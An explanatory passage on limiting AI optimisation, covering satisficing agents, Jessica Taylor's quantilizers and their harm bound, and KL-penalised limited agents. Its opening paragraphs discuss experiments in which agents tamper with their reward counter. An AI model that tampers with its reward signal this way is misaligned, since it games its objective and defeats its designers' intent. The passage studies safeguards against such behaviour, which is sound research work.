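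The agents in these experiments maximised a bounded reward, which SatisfIA's hypotheses rule out, so the result is more direct evidence against relying on a ceiling alone than against agents that choose among acceptable policies. But the tampered counter also shows a mean of 26 and an SD of 0. A constrained robot whose goal refers to the counter therefore has no reason to prefer the market to tampering, and if it chose between them at random, it would sometimes tamper.

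### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed a different kind of restraint, called a quantilizer. It starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as the things people do when they go shopping. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks at random from the top share q, say the best 10 per cent. This limits how far it departs from normal behaviour, without needing a list of unacceptable outcomes.

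If γ(a) is the trusted probability of a plan a, the quantilizer picks that plan with probability at most γ(a)/q. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. For any harm that is never negative, it follows that

average harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average harm under the trusted distribution

If people cause a serious accident on one shopping trip in a million, a quantilizer with q = 10 per cent causes one on at most one trip in 100,000. This bound holds even if the quantilizer's score is wrong and it cannot identify which plans are dangerous, but the clauses on outcomes depend on predicting the dangers.

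The bound also addresses the objection about building maximisers. People getting apples hardly ever write a powerful optimiser, so the quantilizer will hardly ever write one either. It will also rarely tamper with the counter, provided people rarely do.

The quantilizer's safety bound is weak for hard tasks. If only one trusted plan in a million succeeds, the quantilizer has to set q to about one in a million to succeed reliably, and the bound then allows an accident on every trip. Long tasks cause a similar problem. A robot that picks a whole plan from the top tenth multiplies the risk by at most 10, but one that picks each of six steps separately from the top tenth may multiply it by a million. Choosing among whole policies avoids this multiplication, but SatisfIA's members point out that there are soon too many policies to search. Dima and colleagues can make their planner quantilize when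 it tracks one quantity, but not several.

The two approaches can work together. A robot could draw whole policies from those that people use and keep the first one whose predicted distribution satisfies the apple goal. If half of people's policies pass, no policy becomes more than twice as likely as before, so the average harm at most doubles, even if the robot's predictions are wrong.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* studies a related compromise, a limited agent that maximises λ times the substitute reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a random choice among the best uninformed policies. The KL penalty on language models works similarly. The paper proves that a sufficiently limited agent can do better than the uninformed policies even when its reward is specified in modest detail, and calls this Goldilocks' Law. A designer still has to choose λ, as the designer of a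 quantilizer has to choose q. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can determine in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm, and concludes that general-purpose systems need a limit on optimisation as a matter of principle.
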